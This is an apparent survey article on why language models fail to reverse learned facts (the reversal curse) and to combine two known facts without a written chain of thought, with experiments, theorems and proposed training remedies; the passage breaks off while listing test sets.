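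A model with zero accuracy could still have learned something, because the right name might have become more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues checked this for the name-first facts by comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random wrong one. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models, three at each of four sizes. The right name was slightly less probable on average in 11 of the 12, but all the models learned the same 30 facts, so these are not 11 independent results.

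Changing the training settings, using a larger set of 40,000 documents, and switching to a different family of models (Llama) did not help. Neither did replacing facts with instructions. Llama models trained on instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]" got more than 80% of new questions right. Those trained on instructions that put the answer before the question got less than 7% right, even though the training data included 1,000 worked examples.

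These experiments all used fine-tuning, and a model might learn facts differently if they were in its training data from the start. A few days after Berglund and colleagues published, Allen-Zhu and Li reported the same failure in models trained from scratch. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes and repeats the experiment. The training text contains biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's full name. For half of the people, it also contains question-and-answer pairs in which the question gives biographical details and the answer is the name. When tested with such questions about the other half, the model named 0.0% of them, even when the question included all six biographical details.

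Grosse and colleagues estimated how much each training document affects a given answer, using models of up to 52 billion parameters. According to Berglund and colleagues' summary, documents in which A came before B influenced the answer "B" far more than documents in which B came first. Similarly, translation examples with the Mandarin first had little influence on translation from English into Mandarin. The method relies on approximations and the models were private, but the result does not depend on fine-tuning.

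### The celebrity test

The question about Tom Cruise's mother comes from a larger test of real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named 79% of the parents, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they then asked for a child of each parent, it named the celebrity in 33% of the pairs.

Part of this gap comes from how the pairs were chosen. The paper kept only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so its score on that question is 100% by construction, and its score on the child question will look worse if it ever fails. But selection can't be the whole explanation. Even if GPT-4 could have named the child for all 427 excluded pairs, it would have succeeded on only 47% of the 2,000, compared with 79% for parents. The scoring was also generous, because a parent may have several children, so GPT-4 was asked ten times and one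 correct reply counted as a success.

To check whether GPT-4's results were only due to training to protect people's privacy, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama models that had not been trained in how to behave with users. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

The test is only suggestive, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the text rarely put the parent first, since people write about Tom Cruise's mother more often than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. If so, the result fits the reversal curse. But an obscure name may also be a poor cue, regardless of which name came first in the training text.

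The reversal curse is hard to see with popular facts, because a large training set contains them in both orders. Golovneva and colleagues expect it to persist for rare facts and for text that people nearly always write in one order. In March 2024, GPT-4 correctly told them which line follows "Gave proof through the night that our flag was still there" in the US national anthem, but when they asked which line comes before that next line, it answered incorrectly. People also have trouble with reversed order. Berglund and colleagues point out that we recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, although they know of no human case as extreme as GPT-3's.

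These results are weak evidence about today's leading models. Testing properly for the reversal curse requires control over the training data, so most of the later work uses open models or small ones trained for the purpose. Asking a newer model about real people has the same weakness as the celebrity test. A reasoning model can also work around the problem, without removing it, by listing candidates and checking each one.

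### When does the reverse follow?

"A is B" implies "B is A" only if "is" expresses identity rather than description. Berglund and colleagues intended each of their descriptions to fit exactly one person, so their facts can be reversed. The sentence about Barrington can be reversed only if the film had a single director. If it had two, "Barrington" would be an incomplete answer to "Who directed it?"

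With other relations, the reverse needs a different word. "Alice's husband is Bob" entails "Bob's wife is Alice", given that Alice is a woman. A model that reversed everything it read would also turn "An apple is a fruit" into "A fruit is an apple", a mistake that *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) calls "over-reversal".

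Berglund and colleagues also argue from statistics rather than logic. Writers often vary the order of a sentence, so a text collection that contains "A is B" is more likely than others to contain "B is A". A model trained only to predict text should therefore assign a higher probability to "B is A" after training on "A is B", but GPT-3 did not.

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) concludes that word order is the main cause of the failure. Its controlled experiments were designed to separate the effect of word order from another possible cause, that the models did not know which relation is the inverse of which. When training included both orders, forward and reverse accuracy were almost the same.

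### What training changes

A model simple enough to write out as a table shows how the failure can arise. Each row below is the name in the question, each column is a possible answer, and each entry is a score. The model converts the scores in each row into probabilities, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. All the scores start at zero, so each of the four names has a 25% probability of being the answer.

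We now train the model for one step on "Alice's husband is Bob" and one on "Carol's husband is Dan". If p is an answer's current probability, the usual training rule raises the score of the right answer by 1 − p and lowers every other score in the same row by p (with a step size of 1). This gives:

| Name in the question | Alice | Bob | Carol | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
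| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With more training, Alice's row gives almost all the probability to Bob. Bob's row stays at zero, because no training sentence required a prediction from "Bob" and nothing in the table connects Bob's row to Bob's column. If we ask for Bob's wife, Alice is therefore exactly as probable as Carol, much as GPT-3 gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

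According to Jeon and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2024 for a simplified, single-layer *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models. During training, the probability of the forward answer approaches one, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

A real model has no separate entry for each pair of names. It represents names as patterns over a shared set of numbers, so training on Alice also changes weights used for Bob. Berglund and colleagues suggest why the model still doesn't learn the reverse. An update might add information about Bob to the model's representation of Alice, and it would make sense to add information about Alice to its representation of Bob as well. But the update depends only on the error in predicting Bob from Alice, and reducing that error doesn't require the model to be able to predict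 Alice from Bob.

### Recognising a name the model cannot recall

Learning a fact in only one direction can still help a model answer the reverse question if the answer is among the options given. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented facts. On facts that stated the name before the description, the models scored below 4% when they had to produce the name from the description, but they picked the right name 65 to 78% of the time when given four to choose from.

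Lin and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that models cannot grasp the equivalence of A and B, but it does not show that training filled in Bob's row. Once "Alice" is among the options, a model can start from each name, recall what it knows, and compare that with the question, which requires only Alice's row. The models do seem to work this way. When the researchers told models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing, every model began that fact with a name in at least 70% of cases.

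The same tendency makes the models fail on facts they can otherwise recall. On description-first facts, they scored 85 to 94% when they produced the name without options, but only 22 to 31% with multiple-choice options, where guessing would give 25%. The options apparently lead a model to start from the names, and it has not learned to get from those names to the descriptions. One model wrote that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies", although its training text named Uriah Hawthorne as the composer.

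In most reversal failures, the model fails to recall the reversed fact but doesn't contradict itself. It does contradict itself if, when asked who composed a symphony that has only one composer, it names Hawthorne without answer options and Pendleton with them.

### A theorem, and a way round it

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a one-layer transformer that reads a name and a relation, such as "Bob" and "wife", and gives equal attention to both. Each name is a fixed vector, and "husband" and "wife" are opposite vectors, so the model starts with a representation in which one relation undoes the other.

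Many settings of the weights fit the training facts equally well. Under the theorem's conditions, training tends towards the setting with the smallest *nuclear norm* among those where each right answer scores at least one point higher than every other answer. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is low when a few repeated patterns account for the whole matrix.

The theorem says that if the training set contains only "husband" facts about two or more couples, and this minimum is unique, the model ends up with:

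score of Alice for "Bob, wife" − score of Carol for "Bob, wife" = 0

The same is true of every other wife who is a wrong answer. So the model may be able to tell that the answer is one of the wives, but it has no information about which one.

A second theorem shows that adding sentences with no new information can change this. Ma and colleagues add facts like "The name of Alice is Alice", which they call an *identity bridge*, and prove that the correct wife's name then scores higher than every other name.

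A simplified case with one couple shows why. Suppose the score from Alice to Bob must be 1. The matrix with the smallest nuclear norm has zeros everywhere else, including the entry x from Bob to Alice. The identity sentences also require a 1 from Alice to Alice and a 1 from Bob to Bob. For any x up to 1, the nuclear norm is now:

√((x − 1)² + 4)

The sum of the singular values of a two-by-two table with three ones and an unknown entry x is about 2.24 when x is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x is 1. A table of all ones repeats a single pattern, so it is simpler than a table with a 0 in it, and training fills in the missing 1.

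Ma and colleagues tested the idea on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using 100 invented couples. Training on the "husband" facts alone gave a reverse accuracy of about zero, and adding identity sentences raised it to about 50%. The plain sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, so they had to rephrase it as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeat each forward fact six times.

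That wording is less neutral than the plain version, because it trains the model to answer a question about a wife with Alice's name. It never puts "Bob" and "Alice" together in reverse order, so the model still has to make that connection. But it also teaches the shortcut of repeating whichever name follows "wife of", and the model sometimes says that Bob's wife is Bob.

The method is fragile in other ways. Accuracy was close to 100% with names one token long but fell to 10% with names of three tokens. It also ranged from 12% to 55% depending on a training setting called weight decay, and the main experiments used the value that gave 55%.

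### One concept in two roles

The theorems assume that the vector for each name is fixed. Wang and Sun (2025) let the model learn these vectors in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* and found that an ordinary transformer can then learn to reverse facts, as long as it does not have to process names.

In Wang and Sun's first experiment, a single vector represented each person and each relation, and the model chose its answer from these vectors. There were six pairs of opposite relations. The training data contained each fact in both directions for five-eighths of the people and in only one direction for the rest, and the test asked for the missing direction. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank the model gave the right answer, so always ranking it first would score 1 and always ranking it second would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, but these are the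 best results from any point in training, so they are somewhat optimistic.

This does not refute the theorems, which assume fixed vectors and a training set with no reversed facts, but it shows that next-token prediction is not the only obstacle. When Wang and Sun gave each person a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0% at every network depth they tried.

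Wang and Sun propose two causes. The first is that the model fails to connect a concept's roles as input and output. When the model reads "Bob", its early layers combine the tokens into a representation of the person. When it is about to output "Bob", its late layers build a representation that leads to the right tokens. They conjecture that training does not bind these two representations together, much as the table above has a row and a column for Bob with no connection between them. They regard this as a case of the *binding problem* in cognitive science, the question of how a brain or network combines scattered information into a single concept.

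The second cause is interference between similar names. Let a and b be the model's representations of two people, and α and β the activity of the neurons that produce them. If L is the model's error and η is the step size, one training step changes a by:

−η(‖α‖² ∂L/∂a + αᵀβ ∂L/∂b)

The first term is the correction that a needs. The second is b's correction, which also affects a in proportion to αᵀβ, the overlap between the two patterns of activity. The patterns for two people who share a surname are likely to overlap more than the patterns for two who don't, so what the model learns about one person disturbs what it has learned about the other.

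To test the first idea, they built a model that predicts a representation of the answer instead of the next token. Training compares this prediction with the representation the model forms when it reads the answer's name, which ties the two roles together. The model, a version of the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), could reverse facts. It did worse in deeper networks, where interference builds up, and when more people shared a name, as the second idea predicts. When 20 people shared each first name or surname, some deep versions scored close to zero.

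Adding a *memory layer*, which in effect gives each full name its own entry, greatly improved the results. A standard transformer with the same layer still failed, so interference can't be the only obstacle.

These experiments show that connecting the two roles is enough to make reversal possible in a small artificial world. They do not measure how far apart the roles are in an ordinary language model. The design also requires knowing in advance where the concepts are in the network, and the memory layer assumes that each person has exactly one name. Wang and Sun acknowledge that both depend heavily on "human scaffolding".

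### Training in both directions

Most other remedies train the model directly to predict A from B. Golovneva and colleagues train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. In the backward copy of a sentence about Tom Cruise's birth, "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" comes before "Cruise", so the model, which still predicts from left to right, has to predict the son from the mother.

The backward copy of the training text has to keep names intact. In a test with invented code words, reversing the order of all the words gave 95.8% accuracy on reversed facts for two-word names but only 2.0% for five-word names, probably because the model had learned the names backward. Keeping the words of each name in order gave 100% at every name length. Reversing the order of random segments of the text worked just as well, as long as the segments could be at least as long as the names.

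Training with random segments raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Berglund and colleagues' invented facts. When the model was asked about the facts in reverse, accuracy rose from 0% to 99% for name-first facts and from 4% to 70% for description-first facts. The gains on real facts were much smaller. Golovneva and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in both directions and compared it with one trained on two trillion tokens forwards only. Given ten attempts, the model trained in both directions named a parent's celebrity child in 10.4% of cases, compared with 3.9% for the forward-only model.

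That version kept names intact in only 5% of the backward text, because finding the names takes a lot of computation. A model trained with random segments did only slightly worse on standard tests of general ability, averaging 48.8% compared with 49.4% for the model that had seen twice as much text.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, kept the training text the same and changed what the model has to predict. They used GLM, which can train either on predicting the next token or on filling in blanks using the words on both sides. After next-token training on the name-first facts, both sizes of GLM scored 0% in reverse. After blank-filling, the smaller one scored 88% and the larger one 74%. Because the model and the facts were the same, this is good evidence that the training task contributes to the curse. A similar task, adapted for Llama,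 improved its accuracy by about 70 points.

Hiding "Alice" in "Alice's husband is Bob" fills in Bob's row of the table. But Jeon and colleagues point out that this does not fully explain the result, because the blank comes before "Bob" in training and after it in "Bob's wife is ___". A model could in principle learn to fill in one blank without learning to fill in the other.

Their explanation concerns *masked diffusion models*, which write by starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several passes. In a one-layer version, the support that "Bob" gives to "Alice" as the answer is a product:

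support = α × Y

Y is the strength of the stored link from Bob to Alice, which is the same wherever the words appear. α is the attention from the blank to "Bob", which depends on their positions. Training with the blank on the left strengthens Y, and the model can then use the same Y to answer a question with the blank on the right, provided that some attention still reaches "Bob".

To test this, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on pairs of letters, always in the same order. The diffusion model got 34 to 56% right in reverse, depending on sequence length, while a next-token model got 0%. They then changed how the diffusion model represents position. As the theory predicts, accuracy on ten-token sequences was lowest (11.5%) with a method that mixes position into the stored link, higher (43.1%) with the standard method, and highest (99.8%) with one that alters attention only by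 adding a fixed amount for distance.

The letter task contains no relations, so the model never has to learn that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". Jeon and colleagues say their theory does not explain how a model learns this. They also fine-tuned LLaDA, a full-size diffusion model, on facts about parents and children stated in one order. The probability of the right answer to the reverse question rose steadily but stayed below that of the right answer to the forward question.

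The table compares the remedies. The scores come from different tasks and models, so they do not show which remedy is best.

| Remedy | How it links B to A | Reverse accuracy without and with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Backward copies of the text (Golovneva and colleagues) | The model predicts A after reading B | 0 and 99 |
| Blank-filling (Lv and colleagues) | The model fills in a hidden A with B in view | 0 and 74–88 |
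| Diffusion model (Jeon and colleagues) | As above, with a link that does not depend on position | 0 and 34–56 |
| Identity sentences (Ma and colleagues) | The simplest weights that fit the data include the link | 0 and about 50 |
| JEPA with a memory layer (Wang and Sun) | The model uses one representation for reading and predicting a concept | 0, and well above 0 on a ranking score |

### One fact or two entries?

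A model that answers correctly in both directions may have learned one fact that it can use either way, or two separate facts that happen to agree. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried to find out which. They compared BERT-style training, which masks words anywhere in a sentence, with a method for next-token models that puts a masked copy of the sentence before the full one. Training included both directions for most facts but only "A > B" for the test facts, where the question gave B and asked for A.

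On the invented celebrities, BERT-large scored 86.4% and Gemma 3 4B scored 45.0%, while models given ordinary next-token training scored close to zero. The researchers then repeated the training without hiding A, and reverse accuracy fell to 0% for both methods on all three sets of facts. If learning B from A had stored a single fact usable in both directions, the models should still have answered some reverse questions correctly.

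A model might fail simply because it was never trained to produce the name. That explanation is less likely for one of the three sets, where the same 1,000 invented entities seem to serve as both A and B in different facts. Accuracy fell to 0% on that set too.

The result may also explain a disagreement about BERT. Golovneva and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li as showing that BERT-like models do not escape the curse, but Coda-Forno and colleagues' version largely escaped it. In their simplest test, BERT-style training succeeded reliably only when it sometimes hid A and sometimes hid B, so success may depend on which words the training hides.

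They also compared the models' internal states just before the answer. A model's state for "A > B" was far from its state for the reverse of the same fact. This is weaker evidence, because the model is about to output B in one case and A in the other, and that alone could make the states differ.

A second test looked for a consistent shift from a fact to its reverse, using a simple classifier to distinguish such shifts from the difference between two separate facts. With Gemma, the classifier did no better than chance, even when the other fact was unrelated. With BERT, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same A. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models store the two directions as distinct entries, though they note that the test would miss a nonlinear relationship.

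Berglund and colleagues cite work by Meng and colleagues, whose method for editing facts in a model's weights changes only one direction. If a model has learned a marriage in only one direction, it lacks the answer to the reverse question. But if it has learned both directions and an editor changes Alice's husband from Bob to Dan, the model may contradict the edit by still saying that Bob's wife is Alice.

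## Can a model combine two facts it knows?

Reversing a fact requires only one premise, but many ordinary questions require two. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model must know who Russ is married to and where that person was born. This is a *two-hop question*, and the unnamed spouse who links the two facts is the *bridge entity*. Suppose a model says that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, but names another city when asked where Russ's spouse was born. If Russ has only one spouse, the three answers cannot all be true.

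### The compositionality gap

In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often failed two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts, even when they answered both component questions correctly. They called this the *compositionality gap*:

compositionality gap = two-hop questions missed despite knowing both facts / two-hop questions for which the model knows both facts

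*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as giving the birth year of a book's author or the capital of the country where a park is. The gap fell from 72% in a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in one with 405 billion, but the largest model did no better than one with 70 billion. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which could reason for up to 2,000 tokens before answering. Reasoning helped DeepSeek's models less, reducing the gap from 41% to 31%.

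Even a model that combined facts perfectly could show a gap, because a two-hop question rewords both facts. Suppose a model that recalls a fact in one wording has a 90% chance of recalling it in another wording. If the errors are independent, the model will recall both facts only 81% of the time. The other 19% would count towards the gap, even though the model combined every pair of facts it recalled. A gap as small as o4-mini's could arise this way.

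### Right answers without a second hop

The gap can also be too small, because a model may answer a two-hop question correctly without combining two facts. For example, a model asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may answer "Yoko Ono" because her name often appears near the song's title. If the answer is a country, the model may guess a common one.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the bridge entity inside a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used the *logit lens*, which converts the model's internal state at an intermediate layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When the model translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish answer. But when the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the logit lens usually showed no sign of the director. How clearly the bridge appeared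 explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy between tasks. The logit lens might miss a bridge stored in another form, although a second decoding method gave similar results.

A stricter test from 2024 tried to exclude such shortcuts. One of its questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The test left out questions whose starting name and answer might have appeared together in training text. It also excluded cases where a model could guess the answer or get it from only part of the question. The first exclusion is uncertain for commercial models, because their training text is private.

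The best models combined the facts in about 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in about 5% when it was a year, so a single overall figure is not very informative. Countries may be easier because people often connect a place to facts about its country, for example when they mention the currency used in Lyon, but rarely connect an actress to the Olympics through a year.

### Two invented facts

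In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts to remove the uncertainty about training text. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 chains like the one from Russ to Hay to Showing. For 450 of the chains, the training data included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with a chain of thought, so the models could practise the task. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts, each in 30 wordings, and the models were then tested on the two-hop question.

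The models learned the separate facts and could generally combine them in a chain of thought. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models gave the right city about the same probability as a city taken at random from the other test answers. Similarly, when GPT-3 was tested on reversed facts, it gave the right answer about the same probability as a random one.

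The model may store the two facts in the wrong order, but this probably doesn't fully explain the failure. Each token passes through the layers only once, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in layer 10 and Russ's marriage in layer 20, the model finds Hay too late to look up the birthplace. But if the facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy would be around 50%. The model also failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the first facts and layers 12 to 24 on the second.

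They then rewarded Llama during training for representing the bridge entity partway through the network. It learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones, and its two-hop accuracy did not improve.

Llama did better when both facts were in the same training document, or in the prompt among ten other chains. The same-document result is weak evidence of reasoning because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model that reads about Russ, Hay and Showing in one document can learn to predict "Showing" directly from "Russ".

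Models can also fail to combine two facts when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question that required combining one birth year with one statement. Guessing would score 33.3%. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, scored about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

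### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues had their clearest success when they mixed invented and real facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked about real properties of Scala, such as who created it. The experiment used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, on different subjects. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without a chain of thought. If it could recall the real fact on its own for every question it answered correctly, it combined about 31% of the pairs it could recall, a compositionality gap of about 69%.

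Hassan-Virtanen does not exist, so the model can't have memorised a link between her and Scala's creator from its original training data, and nothing about her name suggests a programming language. Other sets may not rule out guessing as well as this one does. In one example her country of birth is Finland, and Virtanen is a Finnish surname. A model can therefore combine two facts without writing down the bridge, and the failure with two invented facts does not show that models are generally unable to do so.

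The result also means that separate documents alone cannot explain the failure, because the invented and real facts never appeared together either. A second fact learned in fine-tuning must differ in some way from one learned in the original training. Balesni and colleagues found that learning rate, number of passes through the data and use of paraphrases did not explain the difference.

### Newer models on real facts

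Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium? Rubidium's atomic number is 37, and Roger Martin du Gard won the prize in 1937. By 2026, the best models could answer many questions like this without writing anything first. The table gives the percentage correct.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
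| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

The questions combine facts about ages at death, award winners, US states and chemical elements, so the starting point and the answer are seldom related. Each type of question has many possible answers, and always giving the most common one would score less than 5%. The set also leaves out familiar descriptions such as "the 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. These controls make shortcuts unlikely by using unusual combinations of facts, but they don't include a search of the training text.

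Missing knowledge explains little of the failure, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of single-hop questions correctly and 96.8% of multi-hop questions when it could reason first. But without reasoning, it did worse than the older Opus 4.

Gemini's scores need more caution, because users cannot turn its reasoning off. The test supplied the start of Gemini's reply and marked any response with reported reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning might still have gone unreported, but it should have helped Gemini on four-hop questions, where Gemini scored at or near chance like every other model tested.

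The table's figures for Opus 4 and Gemini also depend on *filler*, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. Without it, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. Filler contains no information about the question, but it gives the model more tokens to compute over. The extra tokens probably help by letting the model do more work in parallel, such as trying several times to recall the same fact. They don't let it do more steps in sequence, because each token still passes through the same layers once.

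Many of these questions have a year as an intermediate fact, a type of question that the best models in 2024 failed to answer. The two sets of questions differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the weakness with years was evidently not permanent. Informal tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggest that it can handle four or five hops even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

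### Why the second lookup fails

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong inside a model by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about an invented world with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 randomly chosen facts, for a total of 40,000. A two-hop question consisted of three symbols, the starting entity and two relations, as in "Russ, spouse, birthplace".

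The model learned all 40,000 facts individually. It also trained on 273,600 two-hop questions that combined facts from 95% of the set. These are the *practised* facts. The model saw the other 5%, the *unpractised* facts, only individually. Zhang and colleagues then tested four kinds of new question, whose names use I for a practised fact ("in-distribution") and O for an unpractised one ("out-of-distribution").

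| Test | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Test-OI | Unpractised | Practised | Over 80% |
| Test-IO | Practised | Unpractised | Near zero |
| Test-OO | Unpractised | Unpractised | Near zero |

The model first memorised its training questions, later succeeded on Test-II, and later still improved on Test-OI. Even after 3.5 million training steps, it could not use an unpractised fact as the second hop. Zhang and colleagues' explanation, with Russ and Hay in place of the symbols, is as follows:

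1. By layer 5, the model has combined "Russ" and "spouse" into a representation of Hay, which it holds at the position of "spouse".
2. At the position of "birthplace", layers 6 to 8 retrieve that representation and use it to look up Hay's birthplace.
3. When the model learns the single fact "Hay, birthplace, Showing", the lower layers do the whole lookup. The upper layers receive a representation of Showing and only have to turn it into the word.
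4. The upper layers therefore never learn Hay's birthplace unless it is also the second hop in some training question. The lower layers do store it, but by the time the model has worked out that Russ's spouse is Hay, it has already passed those layers.

The researchers tested the first two steps with activation patching. They took a two-hop question from the training set and replaced the layer-5 representation of the bridge entity with a representation of the same entity from a different fact. For example, they might replace the representation of Hay as Russ's spouse with that of Hay as somebody else's employer. If the model still gives the right birthplace, the upper layers can use either representation.

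Early in training, such replacements usually failed. Replacements from practised facts began to work at about the time accuracy on Test-II rose, and those from unpractised facts did so later, as accuracy on Test-OI rose. This explains why an unpractised fact can serve as the first hop. Once the model represents Hay in much the same way whichever fact leads to her, the upper layers can continue from there. Replacing the bridge's representation with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using it.

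Another experiment supports the third step. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the upper layers from reading the entity's position in a single-fact question, accuracy hardly changed. When they stopped the same layers from reading the bridge in a two-hop question, accuracy fell almost to zero. Blocking the lower layers instead reduced accuracy on single-fact questions but not on two-hop questions.

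They then trained the upper layers directly on the unpractised facts, feeding in the model's internal representations of an entity and a relation instead of the symbols. The extra training included no two-hop questions built from these facts, but accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO improved substantially. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the training supplied the one thing the upper layers were thought to lack.

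### Using the same layers twice

A simpler remedy is to make the upper layers identical to the lower ones. A *looped* transformer runs text through a block of layers, then runs the output through the same block again. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four. Both passes can then use any fact stored in those layers, so the model can find Hay in one pass and her birthplace in the next.

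This works only if the model's representation of Hay at the end of the first pass is much the same as when her name is in the question. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge's representation at layer 5 with its representation at layer 1, using a similarity score where 1 means that the two point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The score was about 0 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. A chain of thought also avoids the problem, because once the model has written "Hay", the name goes back in at the bottom layer like any other word.

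The table shows the percentage of questions that looped models got right. The last two rows use sentences built from Wikidata, a database of real facts, instead of invented symbols.

| Model and data | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-style, real facts | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
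| Llama-style, real facts | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

Zhang and colleagues also give lower figures for looped training on symbols, about 80% on Test-OI and 60% on Test-OO, perhaps because the model had a different depth. Depth matters, since a looped model with only four layers got about 10% on Test-OO and trained less stably. Looping lets a model reuse a fact, but the model still has to learn representations that work in both passes.

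### From eight layers to a large model

Zhang and colleagues' results match Balesni and colleagues' surprisingly well. Two invented facts that a model has learned only individually correspond to Test-OO, which the small model failed. An invented fact followed by a real one corresponds to Test-OI, which the small model mostly passed. This second match assumes that Llama's original training gave it practice in using the real fact as a second hop. Neither study tested that assumption, but it is plausible because people refer to things like Scala in many indirect ways. More practice of this kind might also explain why models in 2024 did so much better with countries than with years.

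Balesni and colleagues suggest a slightly different cause. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" may produce a representation of Hay that works for outputting her name but not for looking up facts about her. (Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to a similar split between input and output.) In Zhang and colleagues' model, by contrast, the representation of the bridge entity eventually becomes usable, but the upper layers lack the second fact.

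Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, looked for the fault in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, they correctly combined facts from their original training 51 to 55% of the time. After fine-tuning on a changed first fact, such as a person's new country of citizenship, they correctly answered only about 30% of two-hop questions that used it. Shi then replaced the bridge's internal state in the middle layers with the state that the original model had when it read the new country's name. On one form of the questions, accuracy had been between 21 and 28%. The replacement raised it to about 55% in Qwen2.5 and to between 35 and 51% in the other two models. Inserting the state for an unrelated entity gave at most 20%.

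These models could do the second lookup, but fine-tuning had not produced a representation of the bridge entity that the later layers could use. This supports Balesni and colleagues' explanation for new first facts. The small model, by contrast, eventually handled unpractised first facts well, possibly because it trained for longer. Its representations of the same entity took a very long time to converge, and fine-tuning may stop well before that.

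Shi's results are less informative about Zhang and colleagues' main claim, that models cannot use an unpractised second fact. The fine-tuned models answered 81 to 89% of the questions correctly when the new fact came second, which seems to contradict the claim, but they could succeed by repeating the phrase that fine-tuning had just trained them to produce, because that phrase was the right answer.

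The eight-layer model may be a poor guide to large models for other reasons too. Its training data stated each fact in a single form, whereas a large model's training data states a well-known fact in many wordings and contexts, and the large model may store that fact in several layers. The researchers also had to make up the mixture of single facts and two-hop questions, and nobody knows how it compares with ordinary text. The order of the steps may also differ, since *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions the assumption that large models work through the hops in layer order.

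Results from the small models suggest why long chains are hard to handle without writing out the steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on questions with two, three and four hops. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and the amount of training data needed grew exponentially.

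## When a model is taught a new fact, does it learn what follows from it?

Text that teaches a model a new fact rarely states what else must now be true. If the model does not infer these consequences, it may repeat the new fact but still give old answers that contradict it. How much it infers depends heavily on how it is given the fact.

### The same facts in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts in two ways. They either fine-tuned it on a set of texts or put the whole set into the prompt (an eighth of it for the largest sets). They used four sets:

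- *Celebrities*: Berglund and colleagues' invented people. The model had to prefer the right name to three wrong ones.
- *Comparisons*: 100 statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in ten training examples. The test was whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.
- *Syllogisms*: 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model had to pick the conclusion from six statements.
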